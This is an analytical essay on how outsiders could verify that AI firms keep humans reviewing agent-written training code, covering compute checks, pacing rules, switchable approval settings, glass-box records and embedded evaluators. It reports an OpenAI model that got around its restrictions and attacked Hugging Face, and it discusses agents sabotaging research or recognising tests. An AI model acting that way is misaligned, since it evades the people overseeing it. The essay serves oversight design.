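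Repeatability matters most when the parties disagree. If two inspectors report different numbers of chips, a third can count them again. But suppose the inspectors disagree in October about whether an engineer understood a change she approved in March. She may have forgotten the details, or she may know them better than she did in March because she has prepared for the inspectors' questions. Either way, her answers are poor evidence of what she understood when she approved the change.

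In one respect, compute is harder to check than the table suggests. Inspectors can reconstruct past use only from records and intermediate models that the firm kept, and a firm that expects trouble has a reason to discard them. An agreement could make failing to keep them a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of something worse. The same rule could cover missing approval logs, but it would not help inspectors check whether the approver understood the decision, because logs don't record that.

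### Two firms with the same chips and the same model

Two hypothetical firms, A and E, have the same number of staff, 100,000 chips each and identical AI agents. Firm A's engineers approve changes in batches without reading them, while Firm E's engineers study each one. In March, the agents at each firm propose the same 50,000 changes to the training code. All the changes happen to be good, both firms accept them all, and both end the month with the same model.

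At ten minutes a change, Firm E's reviews take more than 8,000 hours, the full-time work of about fifty engineers. Firm A also has fifty engineers whose job title is "reviewer", but they spend most of March in meetings. An inspector counts 100,000 chips at each firm and finds both registers accurate. A tester gets the same scores from both models. Both firms pass every check on compute and capability, although only one has kept its promise about oversight.

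The difference in oversight matters even though the models are identical, because the firms were lucky that nothing went wrong in March. A night watchman who sleeps through a quiet night leaves the warehouse in the same state as one who stays awake, but the owner is paying for what the watchman would do if someone broke in. If an agent proposes a change in April that quietly disables a safety test, Firm E's engineers will probably notice it and Firm A's will not. Tests of April's model might or might not reveal the damage.

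A stronger objection is that real firms wouldn't stay identical for long. A firm that stopped reviewing would presumably do so to gain something. It might let its agents do more work or employ fewer people, which could show up in its accounts. Two of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose for the automation of AI research could detect such changes.

One is the distribution of compute among activities such as training, experiments, serving customers and *internal inference*, which means running finished models inside the company, for instance as coding agents. If a growing share goes to internal inference, the company is probably automating more of its research. The other is the capital share, which Chan and colleagues calculate as:

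capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

As AI systems take over work from people, more of the budget should go to compute and less to salaries.

Neither metric would distinguish Firm A from Firm E in March, because their agents did the same work and they paid the same salaries. Even if Firm A dismissed its fifty idle reviewers, its capital share would barely change. Suppose each reviewer cost $1 million a year. Both firms spend $9 billion a year on compute for research, and Firm E spends another $1 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 90%. Firm A saves $50 million, which raises its share to about 90.4%. Firm E would report about the same figure if it kept every reviewer and paid 5% more for its chips.

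The distribution of compute could even make a firm with better oversight look more automated than one with none. A person reading code uses hardly any processing power, but if Firm E's engineers use AI tools to help them find mistakes, the share of its compute used for internal inference will rise. Chan and colleagues, who offer both metrics as signs of automation, not oversight, warn that more efficient models or changes in customer demand can shift the distribution of compute, and that larger training runs or chip prices can alter the capital share.

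Combined with the number of people available to review, these figures could still sometimes prove that proper review was impossible, though not that it happened. If agents at a firm make 240,000 changes a week and 100 engineers spend their entire 40-hour week on review, the engineers have one minute for each change. An inspector doesn't need to know what the engineers were thinking to conclude that they can't have read 5,000 lines of code in that time. Cigna's review times were damning for the same reason.

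More advanced compute verification could get a little further. The chip and network layers that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to establish which models, data and code a firm used. In principle, the same tools might also show that every change to the training code had an approval attached, which would be valuable evidence of what the previous section called permission. At Firm A, they would correctly show an inspector that someone with the right password had approved every change.

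### Limiting something visible instead

The firms might accept all this and still decide that a limit on compute or capability is enough. The idea has become popular among people who want to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a firm followed a technical rule does not show that the rule solves the problem it was written for. Their warning applies to all such proposals.

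Whether a substitute is good enough depends on why the firms wanted people in the loop. Some may have feared that a rival without reviewers would develop models faster, and a limit on speed addresses that directly. Others may have feared models built from code that nobody had read. For those firms, slower development helps only if people use the extra time to read the code.

**Compute shares.** AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. This leaves 5% for making models more capable. Of its 100,000 chips, Firm A would use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for published safety research, leaving 5,000 for the next model.

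This rule is much harder to check than a limit on total compute, because inspectors have to know the purpose of each job. A firm could pay another company to generate training data on the firm's own chips, record the work as serving a customer, and then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid firms from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would also give auditors extensive access inside each company, although it thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough.

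Safety research poses a similar problem, because even an expert may find it hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. Publication is meant to solve this. If a firm used the published share for capability research, it would pay the full cost while all its competitors could read the results. The firm therefore has little reason to cheat, and the auditor mainly has to check that it published the work. Some sensitive code would be exempt.

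A limit of this kind could make human review much easier. If Firm A's agents had to cut their output from 50,000 changes a month to 5,000, its fifty reviewers would have more than an hour and a half for each change instead of ten minutes. But the rule doesn't require them to look at any of the changes. Firm A could comply fully while its agents ran the 5,000 chips day and night with nobody watching. A cap on the size of training runs would affect the agents even less, since they run on a model that is already trained.

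AI Futures Project's other main option is a compulsory delay, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Companies would probably release the model to the public in the meantime, so outsiders could discover its faults before it passed them on to its successors. The delay would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends.

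This rule would help somewhat with human control, because people would know their agents better before relying on them. But a nine-month-old agent can work without approval just as a new one can. People could also dispute when training finishes. If a firm updates its model slightly every week, either the waiting period restarts with each update or the model will have changed a great deal by the time the period ends.

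The delay is also harder to check than it first appears. Records might show when a training run ended, but an auditor also has to look at what the model does inside the company afterwards and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible "with some iteration", but rivals who don't trust the firm's records of human review may not trust its records of what the model did either.

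**Capability checkpoints.** A third approach would let firms continue until a model reaches an agreed level of ability, then make them stop until someone has assessed it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all leading developers pause certain work if evaluations found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Fist and colleagues would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

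Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Companies could continue training, he says, but would have to take enough time to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. He regards evaluators working inside the companies as the key to verifying any such limit. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for American law. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

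Checkpoints come closest to a promise of human control, because they put people in the loop once per model. Agents could make a million changes that nobody reads between two checkpoints, but they couldn't continue indefinitely without a human decision. A rival could verify some of this from outside, for example by testing the models a firm releases. Checkpoints may matter more than having fifty engineers approve data filters to a firm that mainly fears AI development will escape human control entirely.

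However, the people at the checkpoint would face the same problem as the engineers on a larger scale. They would have to judge a finished model built from changes they didn't follow, perhaps using tests that the model can recognise as tests. If they approve it because the scores look good and they feel pressure from competitors, their oversight is as nominal as Firm A's. Checkpoints also work only if firms test models before using them internally. A firm that waits until public release may already have spent months letting the model build its successor.

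AI Futures Project acknowledges that limits on compute, capability and model use are attractive because people can quantify and verify them, but that they are imperfect proxies for lower risk. In the long run it would prefer independent assessors to estimate the risk that each company creates, with a legal maximum of, for example, 1% existential risk a month. Assessors could then give a company credit for real oversight and penalise it for sham oversight. But they would have to rely on judgement to reach a number, under pressure from the companies, and AI Futures Project concedes that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the risk reports that Amodei wants to require. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he doesn't know how to specify such a report so that a determined company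 would find it difficult to game.

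## Autonomy as a setting that can be switched back

A software setting determines whether an AI agent at one of the five firms waits for an engineer's approval. An administrator can remove the approval step in a few minutes and restore it just as quickly, without changing the agent or the chips.

Suppose inspectors visit Firm A on the first Monday of every month. The firm removes the approval step the day after each visit and restores it the day before the next. When the inspectors submit a test change, they see that it waits for an engineer's approval. This shows that the step is in place that day, but not whether it was in place between visits. Surprise visits would help less than one might expect, since the firm could restore the step while the inspectors sign in.

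The premise concerns only what an inspection of the system can reveal. Records, employees or the firm's results might still show that the firm broke its commitment. The argument predates coding agents and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

### The switch on an armed drone

Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because inspectors could visit military bases and see whether an armed vehicle had room for people. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that they could look for bomb bays, machine guns or mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give the drones up soon. He therefore proposes allowing remotely controlled weapons and banning only those that select and attack targets on their own.

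Inspectors can't tell from outside whether a weapon is autonomous or under human control. A remotely controlled drone may already be able to find, track and rank targets, and need an operator only to give the signal to fire. Gubrud and Altmann observed that making such a drone fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare this option in weapons they had declared to be under human control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, writes that lethal autonomy might sometimes be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a pro-ban viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, describes autonomy as a set of features that armed forces can add to many weapons, if not all. It warns that a state could remove the code before an inspection or add it afterwards.

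Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a program contains no autonomous option, and they expect armed forces to reject inspections of their software as far too intrusive. Altmann points out that even if inspectors found no such option, the state could upload a different version soon after they left.

The ban would allow some weapons to have the mode it forbids in others. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships against incoming missiles, has an automatic mode in which it fires without waiting for a person. Altmann would exempt such close-in defences from the ban, so an inspector who found this mode on a ship would have found nothing illegal. Under the narrow exception in Gubrud and Altmann's convention, the weapon could never engage human targets by itself, but nobody can tell by examining the gun in port whether the crew respected that limit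 at sea.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about inspecting software. He notes that inspectors need to examine only the drone subsystems that must stay under human control, such as the one that releases a weapon. If they can trace every command those subsystems receive to a human source, the rest of the drone can remain secret. To detect later changes, he suggests recording a *hash* of the approved code, a short string computed from a file that comes out different if the file is altered even slightly.

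A hash would expose a drone that still had the wrong software when inspectors returned, but the hash would match if the state had restored the approved version the night before. Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that would stay on the drone and monitor the radiation its electronics give off as they run code, which could in principle catch a change between visits. He offers these mechanisms as starting points that need further research and assumes a cheat with enough resources could find ways around them.

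### Why nuclear inspectors have more time

According to Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defence quoted by Mittelsteadt, verification should catch a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat the benefit, but it doesn't have to catch every violation. How early is early enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a party needs to go from complying to gaining the full advantage of the forbidden activity.

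The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections of civilian nuclear material around a similar calculation. It starts with a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for a bomb. The agency then estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

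The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) explains that the time allowed for detecting a theft or diversion should roughly match the conversion time. Its standard goals, which the agency may relax for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, are as follows:

| Material | Time to convert it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
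| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These figures determine how often inspectors must visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that halving the agency's figure for plutonium to 4 kilograms, the amount the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often.

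The nuclear system offers little reassurance. A well-prepared state could convert plutonium metal in ten days at most, before the one-month detection goal expired. A working paper from NPPP (2014), a research project on nuclear proliferation at the University of Texas, reports considerable doubt about whether the agency can detect a diversion in time even at the few existing plants that process nuclear fuel.

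Still, an inspector who arrives late can find that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing. A state can try to hide the gap, and the methods the IAEA lists include borrowing material from another plant during the inspection and replacing real fuel elements with dummies. These methods require spare plutonium or convincing fakes, which the state has to get past seals and cameras. Firm A can restore its approval step without obtaining substitute material or evading such safeguards.

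The IAEA's method is also hard to apply to an approval setting. If the time between inspections had to match the time needed to change the setting, inspectors would have to come every few minutes, which in practice means watching continuously. There is also no obvious equivalent of a significant quantity, because nobody knows how many unreviewed changes would give a firm a dangerous lead, and the number would depend on what the changes did.

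Removing the approval step is only the beginning of breakout. Firm A gains little from it on the first day, and its agents may have to work unreviewed for months before its next model is clearly better than its rivals'. Breakout from an oversight agreement could therefore take longer than making bomb parts from plutonium. But the inspectors can't use those months, because Firm A can look fully compliant on every inspection day until the new model is finished. In a nuclear programme, by contrast, the material stays missing while the state works on it. Switching quickly may also help the other four firms retaliate, but only after they find out about the breach.

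### Permission modes in coding agents

The switch is no longer hypothetical in software development. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes several settings for what the agent may do without asking:

- **Manual:** the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network.
- **Accept edits:** it changes files in the folder it is working in without asking, but still asks about most other actions.
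- **Plan:** it investigates and proposes changes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.
- **Auto:** a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous.
- **Bypass permissions:** the agent skips nearly all permission prompts.

A user can change modes mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab. A few presses take her from manual to auto mode without a confirmation prompt, and she can switch back the same way. Bypass mode takes slightly more effort because she has to make it available when she starts the session or in her settings.

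Mittelsteadt's hash would not detect any of this, because the program's code is identical in every mode. An inspector could also hash the settings file, but a user can select a mode during a session without changing that file. Sealing the program would also be awkward because Anthropic updates it so often. Outside testers used version 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026, and by late November the manual described features of version 2.1.302.

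Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators disable auto and bypass modes for their staff, and the five firms could agree to do so. This would stop an engineer from turning on those modes herself, but the firm's administrators could lift the restriction just as easily as they imposed it. For a rival to rely on the restriction, someone outside the firm would have to control it, or at least receive an alert when the firm lifted it.

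Users often turn off individual approval, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had chosen to change the setting.

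Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms of the five firms' agreement, these users had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and has an interest in that conclusion, but it may well be right. If so, an engineer might switch off the approval step because she sincerely believes she can supervise the agent better without it, and her firm would still have broken its promise.

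Six months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless the user or her organisation had chosen otherwise, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode. The company also said that auto mode was the default for all its internal use of Claude Code.

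None of this shows that unreviewed code goes into Anthropic's models. A permission prompt covers a single action, such as running a command, while the five firms promised to review each finished change to the training code. An agent can work all night in auto mode and leave the result for an engineer to approve in the morning. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses the agent this way for research. But the rule that an engineer must approve the result before it joins the main code is usually a setting too, and the firm's own administrators control it.

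### Would the testing give it away?

Gubrud and Altmann still saw some hope for a ban despite the software switch. A weapon that can technically fire by itself may still be useless in war, and they expected militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control. Large exercises would be hard to conceal. The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM gives some reasons for such extensive testing. Every repair or new feature can alter a weapon's behaviour and require another round of tests, and soldiers need time and training before they trust a machine that plans or learns.

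This is a good answer for weapons that have to work on the first day of a war. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves, but no general would rely on a swarm of drones that had never flown together without operators. A state that kept the autonomous option switched off in peacetime would take a serious risk by turning it on for the first time in battle.

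The answer is much weaker for AI development, because firms can do the testing in public. The five firms' agreement covers only the code that trains the next model, so Firm A may let its agents work unattended on its website, its billing system or its customers' software, and learn how far it can trust them there. Anthropic tested auto mode for several months with outside specialists and then published the results. If Firm A later let the same agents change training code without approval, it would be using a method that it and its customers had already tried for months.

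Some evidence also suggests that the agents can already handle more freedom than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic measured this at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer, and the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. The increase in the longest turns was smooth and didn't jump when the company released a new model, which suggests that it came partly from users making fuller use of abilities the agent already had. The company calls the difference between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". A firm with such an overhang could break a commitment to keep humans in the loop without first developing a more capable agent in secret.

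Training the next model is harder than maintaining a website, and a firm might find that its unattended agents damaged the model in ways that had not shown up in their earlier work. That risk should make a cautious firm hesitate. But the damage would be the firm's own problem, and its discovery would not be visible to outsiders the way a missile test is.

### Switching the people back

Changing a workforce takes longer than changing a setting, which can be done in seconds. Kallenborn observes that an armed force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, organisation, training and personnel. These can provide clues to what the force is doing, but only as far as the state is open about them. Similarly, a firm that dismissed its fifty reviewers in March could not have fifty competent reviewers in place when inspectors arrived in April. The new ones would have to learn the code, and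 the old ones might have joined a competitor.

A firm that wants to stay ready for inspections therefore has to keep its reviewers on the payroll. This means it can't save their salaries by cheating, but that was probably not its main reason to cheat. In the earlier example, fifty reviewers cost Firm A about half of one per cent of its research budget. If the firm cheats to save time, it will willingly pay that much for reviewers it can show to inspectors.

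Habits are a more serious obstacle to switching back. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment the company commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

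These are the company's own figures, and it published them to explain why it was replacing human approval with a classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a real model. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which probably made them more careful. Even if engineers at the five firms caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half.

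If attention declines this much within a session, it is unlikely to return in full just because an administrator turns the approval step back on. After months without real reviewing, Firm A's engineers would be approving changes to code they no longer knew. The premise therefore needs qualifying, because the firm can start requiring their approval again in minutes, but they may take months to relearn the code. An inspector who questioned the engineers about recent changes would have a reasonable chance of noticing that they couldn't explain them.

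This works best against a firm that has gone without any review for a long time. If Firm A suspends approval for two weeks before a deadline, its engineers will forget very little. Poor answers also wouldn't prove that the firm had changed the setting, since engineers who had clicked "approve" every time might do no better.

### Checking each decision afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann's solution was to check how a weapon is used instead of looking for an autonomous setting. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) explains that it may be impractical to verify that a weapon cannot act autonomously, but still possible to verify that a person controlled each use of force. A state could own a drone with an autonomous option, but whenever the drone fired, the state would have to be able to prove that a human had given the order.

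The proof would come from the tamper-evident record that Gubrud and Altmann's convention requires. When an operator attacks a target, her control station saves the video and other data on her screen, a view of her hands on the controls, the commands she gives, and codes that identify her and her commander. The state keeps this record, which may contain military secrets. A device attached to the station computes the record's hash and stores it with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to examine.

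The drone carries a second glass box, which detects when the weapon fires and records the time. It also receives the hash and time stamp from the control station by radio. The order has to come before the shot, so a weapon that fired first, or fired without receiving anything from the station, would have no valid proof of human control. Inspectors from the treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the battle. Months later they can ask for the full record of a particular attack, compute its hash again and compare it with the one they collected, which won't match if the state has altered even a single bit of the record.

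Altmann suggests that the organisation investigate some attacks chosen at random and others that looked suspicious. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. Weapons that destroy themselves when they strike would need a different procedure, and he acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

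The glass box addresses the software switch by requiring the state to account for every shot, so it no longer matters whether the drone was in manual mode on the day of the inspection. As in the Uber case, the party that claims to have used human judgement has to prove it, and a missing record counts against that party.

The five firms could adopt a similar scheme. Each time an engineer approved a change to the training code, the firm would save the change, what she had on her screen, how long she looked at it and the signature from her personal security key. It would immediately send a hash of this record to an outside body. When the firm finished a model, an inspector could take the final training code, list every difference from the previous version and ask for the matching approvals. If Firm A had removed the approval step for three weeks in March, the changes from those weeks would have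 no approval records, and restoring the setting in April would not create them. The firm couldn't backdate approvals either, because the outside body would have received their hashes too late.

For this to work, the firms would need a substitute for the second glass box. A drone firing its weapon can be detected, and people on the ground usually know they have been attacked, but a change to training code takes effect on the firm's own machines with no outward sign. Firm A could show inspectors a fully approved version of the code and train the model with another. To prevent this, the inspectors would need independent evidence of which code the chips had run. As the previous section described, the chip and network tools that might supply it are still years from withstanding a determined state.

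Even a perfect system would prove only that a particular person had approved a particular change before it took effect. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, although a camera and a personal key make the person's identity harder to fake. They also require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military objective, without relying on the machine's assessment. The record can show that the information was on the screen, but not how she interpreted it.

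In the experiment with Claude Code, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. If a glass box had recorded each session, the result would have been 910 authentic records of a real person giving a real approval at the right time. An inspector who replayed them could see that the testers had approved something they should have refused, but only because the command was obviously dangerous. Records of harmless changes would give the inspector no such clue.

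Inspectors could occasionally slip a bad change into an engineer's queue, much like the planned sabotage in the tests Chan and colleagues propose. They would need access to the firm's approval system while its engineers were working, and some assurance that nobody had told the engineers which changes were planted.

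## Oversight takes place inside the firm

Inspectors would need access to the firm's own machines to slip a bad change into an engineer's queue, because the queue is stored there. Most other traces of a review are there too. Suppose an engineer at Firm A wants a filter that removes duplicate web pages from the training data.

1. At 9:00 she asks an agent to write the filter. The firm's system saves her request, and her manager can look it up. An outside assessor can read it only if the firm has opened its agent logs. No regulator or rival knows that anyone wants such a filter.
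2. By 9:40 the agent has written 600 lines of code and tested them. The log shows what the agent did, but there is no human review yet for anyone to see.
3. At 16:00 the engineer opens the change and approves it. Only she knows whether she read it. Her manager sees her name and a time, and could ask her to explain the code. An assessor with the same records sees what the manager sees, but needs the firm's permission to question her. The regulator and the rivals still see nothing.
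4. At 16:01 the software merges the filter, which means adding it to the main code. The engineer and her manager can see that the merge followed an approval, as can an assessor with access to both the code and the approvals. The regulator and the rivals have neither.
5. Two weeks later, the firm trains a model with the new code. A rival may notice that a data centre is drawing more power, but the chips use the same power whether or not anyone read the filter. A regulator learns about the run only what the firm has to report.

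The manager is the person most likely to find out that the engineer didn't read the filter, but may not want to. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint on Anthropic's work. If the same is true at Firm A, a manager who asks each engineer to explain her approvals will slow the whole team.

### No product and no customer

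The agent that wrote the filter may run on a model that Firm A has never released. A developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company is called internal deployment. When a firm releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. A model that only the firm's staff use has no launch date or customers, and the code it writes goes into another model that may not be released for months.

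Outsiders can miss even serious trouble with an internal model unless the company tells them. OpenAI took one unreleased model offline to build new safeguards after the model got around its restrictions. The company voluntarily described the episode in detail, and Zvi Mowshowitz praises it for doing so in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Outsiders could notice the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Nobody outside Firm A would notice an unread data filter in the same way.

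A rival might try to infer from a firm's progress that its engineers have stopped reviewing. Anthropic wrote in June that public benchmarks cannot be used to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR looked for such evidence at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but was very uncertain. Since evaluators with internal data could not estimate the speedup more precisely, a rival is unlikely to be able to tell from release dates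 whether anyone read the data filters.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The figure comes from a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task itself from only a general instruction, under a person's supervision. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

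To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's models therefore rated their own contribution to the company's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that this is a risk and that the industry has no standard method. An outsider can't repeat the rating without the internal records.

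Even an accurate index would not measure understanding. Suppose two engineers each ask an agent for a data filter with a one-sentence prompt, and one spends the afternoon studying the result while the other approves it unread. The agent has done the same share of the work for each engineer, so both tasks could count as AL4. The index could also stay flat while oversight got worse, for instance if engineers directed their agents as closely as before but stopped reading the finished code.

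Anthropic published separate figures on how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these a week reached a person. The figures don't count any review of the finished code by Anthropic's engineers. But AI systems do almost all of the monitoring, so the monitoring alone would not satisfy an agreement that required a person to approve each change.

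The figures are still useful to the public. If Anthropic keeps publishing them and the 26% rises to 60%, people will know that AI is taking over more of the work, even if the figures are a few points off. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says that outside evaluators will monitor such metrics from inside the company. That would address some of the doubts about a company rating itself, if the evaluators can see the underlying records.

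### What firms have to show outsiders

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, is unusual in covering internal use directly. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the law does not require a person to approve AI-written code, and a summary of risks would probably not include who read the code for a particular filter. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor can't use that law to get them.

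The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its duties for general-purpose models mainly to those that a company places on the European market. Its preamble says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exempts a coding agent that helps build the next commercial model. Firm A could argue that the agent is an internal tool, and a regulator could reply that the product would not exist without it.

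A lawsuit can reveal more than routine reporting because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But bringing a lawsuit usually requires some sign of harm, and the case can take years.

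The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, deals with internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The company and the assessor therefore decide between them whether the assessment covers human review of training code.

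### Evaluators inside the company

The most promising way to observe oversight is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading AI companies to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the tasks he had in mind include making sure that companies follow their safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

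On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. It also says many details are still being worked out, and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

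On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models. It had already let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, try such access over the summer. The table compares OpenAI's new terms with Anthropic's, using the companies' announcements and Mowshowitz's detailed account of the OpenAI agreements.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
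|---|---|---|
| **Accenture**, at Anthropic | Models in training and decisions about them, with access "comparable to an employee's" | Reports of incidents, with no agreed standard for reporting |
| **Apollo Research**, at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
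| **METR**, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward; METR sets its own priorities within the run | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| **Transluce**, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
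| **Goodfire**, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish an evaluation of an OpenAI model. But some of OpenAI's terms protect the evaluators. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

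But the access is much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, technical feasibility or intellectual property reasons, and it selects which staff Apollo may speak to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

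For the five firms, the scope of an assessment matters even more than the assessor's access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for example, will look for models that try to subvert their developers. It could find no such models at Firm A and still miss that the firm's engineers approve changes without reading them.

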